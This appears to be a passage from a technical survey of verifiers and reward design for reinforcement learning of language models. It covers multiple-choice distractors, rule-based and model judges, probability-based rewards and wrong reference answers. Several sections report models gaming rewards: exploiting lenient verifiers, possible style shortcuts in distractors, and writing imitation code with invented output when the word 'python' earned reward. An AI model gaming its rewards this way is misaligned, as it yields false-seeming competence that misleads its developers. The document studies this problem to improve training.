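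A second experiment compared "short" and "long" answers, using two copies of the model and mainly multiple-choice questions. For a short answer, the model had to give only the letter of an option, such as A. For a long answer, it had to give the letter and the full text of the option. The short-answer copy averaged 54.50% and the long-answer copy 53.30%, probably because the verifier required an exact match, so a model that picked the right option but changed a word of its text got no reward. The experiment did not test essays or sentences in the model's own words.

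Du and colleagues, at Tencent, also converted multiple-choice and true-or-false questions to short answers to prevent guessing. They converted proof tasks too, which changes what the model practises. For instance, a task to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² could become a question about the sum of the first 50, with 2,500 as the reference answer. A model can work out the first few sums, notice that 1, 4, 9 and 16 are squares, and square 50 without proving anything. Their model improved considerably on competition mathematics, but they did not measure the effect of the conversion separately from their several other changes, which included much longer rollouts.

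### Multiple choice for answers that are hard to check

Lu and colleagues at Nvidia used multiple choice so that they could keep proofs as training material. Their Golden Goose method, published in January 2026, starts with a text that contains reasoning, such as a forum user's proof or a textbook explanation. GPT-5 replaces several consecutive steps that matter to the argument with a blank. The removed steps become the correct option, and GPT-5 writes wrong options, known as distractors, meant to resemble them in style and length. The model being trained sees the text with the blank and all the options in random order, and a program can check its answer just by comparing letters.

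One example explains why adding ammonia to a copper sulfate solution turns it dark blue. The text says that ammonia acts as a weak base, and a blank replaces the equation for this step. In the correct option, ammonia and water form ammonium and hydroxide ions. In one distractor, ammonia releases an electron, and another shows an oxide ion instead of hydroxide. To choose correctly, a model has to understand the step or at least check that the charges and atoms balance.

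The method produced GooseReason, a set of more than 700,000 questions, from mathematics forums, science textbooks and programming problems that had no tests. For ordinary web pages, which are noisier, GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a coherent passage. Many of the resulting blanks were easy to fill from context, so Lu and colleagues discarded the questions that the model got right in all 16 rollouts.

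They also tried the mathematics questions without options, with another model judging whether the missing steps were right. On more than 83% of these, their heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every rollout, mainly because it tended to ignore the blank and solve the whole problem from the start, rather than because the steps were too hard. With three options, most questions were too easy, because the model could look for flaws in two of them and choose the third. With nine options, more than 70% of the questions were effective, meaning they produced both right and wrong rollouts.

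Lu and colleagues therefore prefer multiple choice, whereas Akter and colleagues found open questions slightly better. The results are compatible because the answers differ in length. Akter and colleagues use answers short enough for a rule to check even without options. Lu and colleagues use missing passages of several sentences or lines of code, which could be correct in many different wordings. Without options, a model would have to judge every attempt, which takes more compute and leads to more mistakes than checking with a rule. Training on GooseReason also improved scores on tests that were mostly not multiple choice, so the model must have learned more than how to pick options.

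### How often guessing pays

A model that picks at random among *n* options earns at least one reward in eight rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)⁸.

| Options | Chance of at least one lucky reward in 8 rollouts | Average number of lucky rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 96% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 9 | 61% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.8 |

Nine options are clearly better than four, but with eight rollouts per question, a model that guesses at random still gets at least one reward on most questions. If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, that lucky guess gets the largest advantage, +2.65.

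Lucky guesses do not systematically reinforce bad reasoning. If the choice of letter is unrelated to the reasoning before it, the rewards push that reasoning in random directions, and over many questions the pushes largely cancel out. However, every reward still makes the correct option for that question more likely, so the model can learn a fact it would never have produced unprompted, because the fact is listed among the options. Open questions do not list the answer, so a higher score after training on multiple-choice questions may come more from newly learned facts than the same score after training on open ones.

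Guessing also makes questions look more useful than they are, because a lucky guess can make a question count as effective. Lu and colleagues measured difficulty over 16 rollouts, and with nine options, a model that only guessed would succeed at least once on about 85% of questions. Their figure of more than 70% means that most questions produce an update, but it doesn't measure how many of those updates teach the model to follow an argument.

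### Weak and strong distractors

Models rarely choose completely at random, because some options are obviously wrong. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the correct option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where λ is the weight of random guessing, *n* is the number of options, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the correct option even when its reasoning is wrong. Weak distractors make *s* large. Suppose that guessing has a weight of one half and that *s* is 0.8. Flawed reasoning then succeeds 52.5% of the time with four options and still 45% of the time with ten. Better distractors that bring *s* down to 0.2 reduce the rate to 22.5% with only four options.

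To test how a distractor's strength affects training, Guo and colleagues reduced ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro to the correct answer and one distractor. They measured strength by sampling eight answers per question from a model and counting how often it chose each distractor. Then they trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on versions with the weakest, a random or the strongest distractor, and tested them on other questions with all ten options.

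| Distractor kept in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 39.87% | 49.36% |
| Random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest | 46.98% | 53.22% |

Weak distractors noticeably hurt the models, especially Qwen. When trained with them, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, and their responses became shorter. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one gained less than a point, so avoiding obviously wrong options evidently matters much more than finding the most tempting one.

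Llama models scored higher on tests with the same number of options as their training questions. On two-option tests, models trained with two options scored 80.27%, and those trained with ten scored 76.98%. On ten-option tests, models trained with two options scored 52.44%, and those trained with ten scored 58.61%. Models trained on multiple choice thus partly learn the layout of the test. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often even when ten letters were available.

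Guo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.1, and then human reviewers, to check how often a model received a reward for flawed reasoning. The rate fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when they increased the number of options from two to ten, and from 26.0% to 11.0% when they replaced weak distractors with better ones.

They obtained the better ones by trial and error. A generator proposes new distractors for a question, the model being trained attempts it, and a distractor stays only if it attracts wrong answers. After seven rounds, they trained both models on the improved version of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared the result with conversion to short answers. The scores are averages over five medical tests:

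| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Best of three conversions to short answers | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Improved distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize gains of about 3.2 points over the untrained models. The improved distractors gained less over training on the original questions (1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama) and over the best conversion (1.7 and 1.0). The tests also favour multiple choice, since four of the five use it. On the fifth, PubMedQA, the converted questions did better for Llama and the improved distractors did better for Qwen.

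It is unclear whether the smaller gains would hold up in repeated runs. In a table of three runs each, Guo and colleagues report averages of 39.33% and 48.59% for training on the original questions. These averages, and the scores on each test, almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results, so the table probably compares the improved distractors with the wrong baseline.

A generator prompted to write tempting distractors will sometimes write a second correct answer. This happened in 222 of 5,000 questions (4.4%). In one, the correct answer was vitamin B1 and a distractor was thiamine, another name for the same vitamin. Guo and colleagues had a model look for such distractors and replace them. Distractors written by the model being trained worked about as well as those from much larger models, perhaps because they better suit its particular misconceptions.

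### Can a model recognize the invented options?

Golden Goose could give a model another way to avoid reasoning. The correct option comes from the source text, and GPT-5 wrote all the others. If GPT-5's style is recognizable, a model could learn to pick the option GPT-5 didn't write without following the argument. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such a difference in style in GooseReason and tested whether models learn to exploit it during training.

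Xin computed five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, for 315,499 options and trained a classifier on them to tell original options from invented ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.562, which is the probability that it ranks a random original above a random invention. Guessing would give 0.5, so the originals and inventions differ only slightly in style, at least in features this simple. A language model can use far more than five statistics and could detect differences that the classifier missed.

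The classifier did worse than chance on programming questions, at 0.416. Xin inspected ten of them by hand, and in every one the distractor was the correct code with a single small change, such as < turned into >, so the two options looked almost the same. Xin treats all correct options as human writing, but Lu and colleagues used solutions written by a teacher model for the programming questions, so those questions had little human style to detect.

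To test whether a model would exploit the difference in style, Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on versions in which a model had paraphrased every option, or restyled it if it was code. Both copies then took a test with reworded options, and the same test with one distractor restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned to rely on style, the restored distractor should have misled it more than the second. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first copy and 2.7 for the second. Xin concludes that the model did not exploit the difference within this amount of training.

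The result is too weak to rule out the shortcut. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run per copy, two rollouts per question and answers of at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The two copies scored between 19% and 30% across the tests, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Models that have barely learned the task are unlikely to have learned a subtle shortcut. The test is also doubtful because GPT-5 wrote the distractor that Xin put back, and a model that had learned to prefer human prose would not be especially likely to choose it. A more convincing experiment would include a wrong human-written passage among the options and use a model that scores well above chance.

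## Comparing a model's answer with the reference answer

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A wrong reference answer can cause either error even with a perfect verifier, but that is a fault in the data. How often a verifier makes each error depends mainly on how it compares the model's answer with the reference answer.

### Four ways to check an answer

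The simplest verifier compares the answers character by character, usually ignoring spaces and capital letters. Exact matching takes very little computation and hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects any correct answer that is worded differently.

A symbolic mathematics checker parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it can accept 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. OpenCompass, a toolkit for evaluating language models, includes a checker of this kind built on the open library math_verify. It first extracts an answer from both the response and the reference. Symbolic checking takes very little compute. Its typical error is the false negative, rejecting a correct answer, because it handles words and units poorly.

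A general language model can act as a judge of whether two answers mean the same thing. Cen and colleagues used a judge for Webscale-RL, where a reference answer can be a whole sentence. The stored answer to their question about deposit insurance is "Yes, Alterna Bank is a member of Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation", and exact matching would reject a plain "yes". But judges accept some wrong answers, and they have to read every rollout. Cen and colleagues trained on 150,000 questions with 16 rollouts each, which requires 2.4 million judgements for one pass through the data. They say that their judge adds "a substantial extra inference cost" and has become a bottleneck for larger training runs.

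Ma and colleagues considered a large judge such as Gemini 2.0 too expensive for General-Reasoner, so they trained a small one, starting from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had produced while they were filtering their questions, together with Gemini's verdicts on those answers. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the rollout, reasons briefly, and ends with "true" or "false". It makes the same kinds of errors as a large judge, but each check costs far less.

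Suppose a question asks for a city's population and the reference answer is "1.5 million people". The table shows how each method would probably treat five responses. The symbolic column assumes a checker that keeps the number and drops the words around it.

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Symbolic checker | General judge | Small trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million people | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
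| 1,500,000 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| One and a half million inhabitants | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 1.5 billion people | No | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| About 1,512,000 people | Arguably | Reject | Reject | Depends on its instructions | Probably accept |

The last response is more precise than the reference answer and rounds to it. Ma and colleagues' verifier accepted a similar answer of 26.32 torr (a unit of pressure) where the reference answer was 26.3.

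If these five responses were the rollouts for one question in GRPO, exact matching would give the first an advantage of +2.00 and the others −0.50 each. Training would then discourage "one and a half million inhabitants" as strongly as "1.5 billion people". The symbolic checker would be worse, because it would give the first response and "1.5 billion people" +1.22 each and the other three −0.82 each. A judge that rejected only "1.5 billion people" would give that response −2.00 and the others +0.50 each.

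### Rules miss correct answers, models accept wrong ones

Ma and colleagues found many false negatives when they applied math_verify to their questions from the web. In one example, the checker rejected a model's answer of 4.9 N·m for the work needed to push a box, although the reference answer was 4.9 J and the two units are equal. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier 78.7%. The gap was especially wide in physics and engineering and narrower in economics, where more questions are multiple-choice. This comparison favours the trained verifier because it had learned from Gemini's verdicts. It also leaves out the answers that Gemini considered wrong, so it doesn't measure false positives.

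They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B for 120 steps, one with each verifier:

| Test | Rule-based verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Mathematics tests | 50.0% | 50.4% |

Training with the trained verifier gave better scores than training with the rules on every test, but not by much. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the difference is three questions. The MMLU-Pro score levelled off after about 60 steps with the rules and kept rising with the trained verifier. The untrained model scored 51.6% on MMLU-Pro, so the rules still produced about three quarters of the trained verifier's gain, despite missing nearly four fifths of the correct answers. Many answers were probably numbers or option letters that the rules could match, and the model could also learn to write answers in a form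 the rules accepted.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied both kinds of verifier in more detail. They collected 8,000 responses to mathematics questions and used GPT-4o to decide which were correct. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. Three widely used rule-based checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the question set. One checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. On Ma and colleagues' web questions, the checkers accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

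The rules also missed correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. A checker that works well early in a project may therefore work less well as the model improves.

Language-model verifiers recognize more of the correct answers but also accept some wrong ones, and a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this weakness. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers did better on such a set after further training but gave poor results when used to supply the rewards.

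A hybrid verifier checks answers with rules first, then uses a model to check only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with rules alone and with a hybrid. The average score on six tests was 55.0 with rules and 57.3 with the hybrid, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. When they trained on Ma and colleagues' web questions, the model trained with a hybrid that included the General-Reasoner verifier scored 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41.4% for the model trained with rules alone.

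They recommend using rules alone where the rules reject few correct answers, and a hybrid elsewhere. For the second stage of a hybrid, they prefer a model that gives its verdict directly, because the verifiers that reasoned first were easier to mislead. The General-Reasoner verifier reasons first but still worked well in their training runs.

### Why systematic errors do more harm

Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. Random errors like these slow training because the difference is smaller than with a perfect verifier, but the model can still raise its average reward only by being right more often.

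Systematic errors depend on what the model writes, so the model can learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

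Random verifier errors delayed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical notation, the models stopped using that notation and then improved normally. When it rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved, though after a longer delay.

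False negatives are harmless in the long run only if the model can find a form of the answer that the verifier accepts. If the reference answer is a whole sentence and the verifier requires an exact match, the model may never produce that sentence, in which case it learns nothing from the question.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. With a tolerance of 10% and a reference answer of 1.5 million, such a verifier would accept anything from 1.35 to 1.65 million. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every rollout earned a reward, so the rewards within each group were nearly all the same, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with the perfect verifier.

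Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start of training, but the model's final accuracy was lower, especially for Olmo, probably because the rewards pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

They also rewarded every response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models kept doing mostly correct arithmetic and their accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", the models began to write imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The damage depended on whether responses with the rewarded word also tended to contain correct work.

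Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten largely fixed the cases where accuracy had levelled off. Preventing the collapse required using it for every second step. A developer might therefore save compute by using a less accurate verifier for most steps and a more accurate one occasionally. But these experiments used planted errors in simple arithmetic. A real judge's errors are harder to identify, and a developer may not have a perfect verifier.

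For questions written from documents, the results favour a strict verifier over a lenient one when neither is accurate. A strict verifier rejects many correct rollouts, but it gives the model fewer chances to earn rewards for wrong answers.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Two methods from 2025 do without a verifier. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, the model reasons about a question but does not write its own answer. The training program appends the reference answer to the reasoning and computes how probable the model finds it there. That probability is the reward. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y\** the reference answer, training maximizes

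$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The formula averages over the reasoning that the model might write.

VeriFree's objective is the same as in ordinary RLVR if only one string counts as correct. Suppose that after some reasoning the model would write the reference answer 30% of the time. A verifier would give a reward of either 1 or 0, averaging 0.3. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which removes the randomness of which answer the model writes. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never makes the training signal noisier and usually makes it steadier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the proof requires a unique answer string and exact matching.

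The steadier reward also helps with unanimous groups. For example, four rollouts might contain reasoning that gives the reference answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the model wrote an answer after each, all four answers would be wrong about 26% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from the question. VeriFree subtracts the average of the other three probabilities from each one, so the first rollout always gets an advantage of +0.47, and the others get −0.07, −0.20 and −0.20.

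Computing the probability of the reference answer takes a single pass through the model. This requires much less computation than having a judge write a verdict, and no second model has to be held in memory. One difficulty is that the model processes text as tokens, and the last character before the answer can merge into a single token with what follows. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by cutting the text one character earlier, and training was unstable without that change.

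#### Why the reference answer should be short

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is 0.73 for three tokens, 0.04 for thirty, and less than 0.00003 for a hundred. A reward based on this probability is therefore close to zero for a long answer, however good the reasoning is. Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions in Ma and colleagues' set whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. About 61,000 remained after they removed low-quality questions.

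Short answers also have fewer alternative wordings. Still, after sound reasoning, a model might be more likely to write "1,500,000" and assign a low probability to the reference answer "1.5 million people". VeriFree can therefore penalize a correct answer, much as exact matching does. Scores improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the reference answers to a mathematics set.

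They compared VeriFree with training that used the General-Reasoner verifier, starting from the same Qwen3 models:

| Model size | MMLU-Pro, verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | 65.9% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree performed about as well as the verifier, and slightly better with the largest model. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, so either method produced most of the improvement. The comparison does not fully isolate the verifier's effect, because training with the verifier also penalized badly formatted answers and answers whose length differed from the reference answer's.

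#### Averaging over the tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, wanted to include longer answers, so they replaced the product of the token probabilities with their average. In their example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the first perhaps low because the model favoured a synonym. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

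The average also penalizes real mistakes less. Suppose the reasoning leads to "1.5 billion people" but the reference answer is "1.5 million people", and the tokens "1.5", "million" and "people" get probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.95. The product is 0.04, but the average is 0.63, even though the answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Reasoning that leads to the right answer should still score higher and so get a larger advantage.

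RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. If the model already gives the answer an average probability of 0.5 and reasoning raises it to 0.8, the reward is 0.3. An easily guessed answer gets little reward unless the reasoning makes it more likely. Without this subtraction, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 52.7%. When the product of the probabilities replaced their average, the score fell to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. This larger drop supports Zhou and colleagues' decision to use only very short answers.

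Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 of Ma and colleagues' questions, leaving out mathematics, and compared it with other versions of the same model on seven tests:

| Method | Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole answer | 49.4% |
| General-Reasoner | Trained verifier | 52.0% |
| RLVR | Rules | 52.6% |
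| RLPR | Average token probability | 53.6% |

The comparison between RLPR and the rules is the fairest because both used the same questions. They differ by only one point. VeriFree did worse than the trained verifier here, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' results. This may be partly because VeriFree is sensitive to prompt wording. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, its average score dropped by eight points with one of three prompt templates, while RLPR's hardly changed.

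Yu and colleagues tested the rewards directly by having people mark responses to 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, then measuring how well each reward ranked correct responses above wrong ones (its AUROC). On the general questions, rules scored 0.61 and the General-Reasoner verifier scored 0.69. Average token probabilities scored at least 20% higher than that verifier. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. If the rules rejected every wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.61 would mean that they accepted only 22% of the correct ones, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' count. On the mathematics questions, the rules scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92.

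#### What the model learns from the reference answer

VeriFree can teach facts more directly than training with a verifier. For each rollout, before any comparison with the others, its update is proportional to

$$\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\left[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. VeriFree therefore raises the probability of the reference answer even if it appears in no rollout, though only slightly if the model gives it a very low probability. RLPR lacks the second term, so it reinforces only what the model wrote. A gain from VeriFree on factual questions is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than the same gain from RLPR.

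Some related methods reward the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, which still distinguishes good reasoning from bad when the probability is tiny. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this reward because a verdict of 0 or 1 gives the model so little information. In the earlier methods of this kind that Zhou and colleagues examined, the term that trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning has full weight however unlikely that answer is. They object that if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, the model still learns to write "six", which could weaken the connection between reasoning and answer.

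Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on Qwen and Llama models in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On mathematics questions with short answers, the probability and logarithm rewards performed similarly. Both did slightly better than a reward of 0 or 1 when the models always chose their most likely next token. The problem that Zhou and colleagues feared did not appear in these scores.

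On long answers, such as proofs, using the plain probability as the reward produced no improvement. Using its logarithm still worked, but only about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the answers, and the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning by rewarding its length or limiting how far the model could change, but both lowered performance.

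## Removing wrong answers and questions that teach nothing

Even a perfect verifier rewards the wrong rollouts if the reference answer is wrong. Pipelines such as Webscale-RL check that the source document supports the answer and that the question doesn't leak it, but a supported answer can still be false. Many questions with correct answers teach the model nothing, because it always or never solves them. Developers try to filter out both wrong answers and these questions, but the two filters can work against each other.

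### How a supported answer can be wrong

The source document may be wrong. If a travel page lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, a generator can produce a question about the capital with "Sydney" as the stored answer, and a model that checks the answer against the page will mark it correct.

A fact can also change after the document appears. According to an article from 2015, the European Union has 28 countries, but it has had 27 since the United Kingdom left in 2020. Putting the year in the question would avoid this.

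Some questions have correct answers other than the reference answer. For example, a passage about thermometers might mention that mercury is liquid on a hot summer day. Anyone who has the passage will see only one answer to the question "Which metal is liquid on a hot summer day?", but a model without it could correctly answer gallium, which melts just below 30 °C.

A wrong reference answer does harm only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Suppose the reference answer to the European Union question is 28, and six of eight rollouts answer 27 while two answer 28. GRPO gives the two outdated answers an advantage of +1.73 each and the six correct ones −0.58 each, so training makes the model worse at this question. If no rollout answers 28, all eight get zero reward and the question has no effect.

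### Can a model learn from wrong answers?

Researchers call wrong reference answers label noise and disagree about how much it matters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, on answers they believed to be wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each training question, took the most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer disagreed with the reference answer. They then rewarded rollouts that matched the wrong answer.

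Training the model on wrong reference answers for 300 steps raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 24.1 points. Correct reference answers raised it by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and a reward for putting anything in the answer box by 13.8. The same wrong answers did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues think the difference comes from what Qwen learned in pretraining. Qwen often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run, and its responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training made it write code more often, whatever the reward. In the revised paper, they attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of an update, which favours responses the model already tends to give. They warn that such gains need not reflect improved ability.

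*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama but suggests that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists both explanations and a third, that stronger models benefit more, and leaves the question open.

Zhu and Kang inspected 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original data listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to remove the supposedly wrong answers that matched. This eliminated 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. About 9.0% of the original set had valid answers missing from its reference data. These were mathematics problems, which usually contain everything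 needed to solve them, so questions separated from their source documents may well have missing valid answers more often.

Training on this cleaned set left accuracy 8 to 10% below that of a model trained on correct answers. Some correct answers may have escaped the cleaning, given the high rate in the first 20, and if so, truly wrong answers do even more harm.

Both studies found that Qwen can improve while training on wrong answers, but they differ on whether the answers themselves contribute anything. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers raised the model's score by 10 points more than training with the format reward, which suggests that the model learned something beyond formatting. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, it raised the score no more than the format reward did. Given several attempts at each problem, their model trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1%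 fewer problems than the untrained model. The cleaning probably explains much of the difference between the studies, but the two teams also used different training software.

Few developers would train on entirely wrong answers, so the results for smaller shares matter more. With 10% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5%, which is small enough that chance may have contributed. They also tried five variants of GRPO with 50% wrong answers. All five scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data. One variant corrects the rewards for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. It assumes that errors are spread randomly across questions, whereas real errors depend on the question.

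Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions that models must turn into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained errors. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. The models scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the originals. The test used corrected questions, so the losses come from the training data. Developers would not knowingly accept such a high error rate, so the result is weaker evidence about datasets with only a few wrong answers.

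*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results between these positions. In a set of about 2,000 questions, it replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs. Llama earned nearly the same rewards in mathematics however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was memorizing the answers.

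### Wrong answers the model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer active if the model sometimes gives it, because training then reinforces it. An answer that the model never gives is inactive and only wastes rollouts. In practice, which kind an answer turns out to be depends on chance. If the model gives each of 400 wrong answers half the time, there is only a 21% chance that all 400 appear with eight rollouts per question.

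They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. They replaced correct answers with either strings the model was unlikely to write (inactive noise) or wrong answers from its current rollouts (active noise). The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, with and without a remedy that replaces suspicious reference answers during training. Before training, the model averaged 24.8.

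| Share of wrong answers | Inactive | Inactive, with remedy | Active | Active, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active wrong answers did more harm at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Inactive ones also did harm, which wasted questions don't fully explain. Raising their share from 10% to 30% cut the number of sound questions from 720 to 560 and lowered the score by 5.8 points. A further increase to 90% left only 80 sound questions but lowered the score by just 2.5 more points. Some of these differences may be variation between runs.

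The remedy relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed with half the answers wrong. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same rate on questions with correct and with wrong reference answers. Only later did the wrongly labelled questions fall behind. The explanation is that both sets share the same model, so reasoning learned from the sound questions also helps with the others. In simplified form, their analysis predicts that correct answers keep gaining on wrong ones as long as

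$$\gamma(1-\rho)\,G_c > \rho\,G_n$$

where ρ is the share of wrong reference answers, γ measures how much learning from a sound question helps on a wrongly labelled one, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on the two sets. If γ is 0.5 and the averages are equal, correct answers win as long as fewer than a third of the reference answers are wrong. If the model never produces the wrong answers, G_n is zero and the condition holds for any share below 100%.

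Online Label Refinement first trains normally for a few passes through the data and records the most common answer to each question. It then replaces the reference answer with the most common one if the share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising and the current most common answer has held that position more often than any other so far. In the experiment with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers chosen this way were correct. Dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20%. On a larger set of 4,000 questions, half of them with wrong answers, the method raised the average mathematics score from 37.8 to 41.4 with active noise and from 40.5 to 46.1 with inactive noise.

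### How far the two studies agree

Zhu and Kang report that wrong reference answers lower accuracy and that standard corrections for noise help little, and Yang and colleagues agree. Yang and colleagues also report a remedy that works, which is consistent with the findings of Zhu and Kang, who tested changes to the training algorithm but not to the answers.

Yang and colleagues' distinction also helps explain why the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's experiment were so damaging. The inequality above assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one. Shao and colleagues had chosen each wrong answer because it was the model's most likely answer, so the assumption failed for nearly every question. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149% more reward on these answers than on correct ones. Replacing the reference answers with the model's most likely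 answers could not have repaired this set, because those were the wrong answers it already contained.

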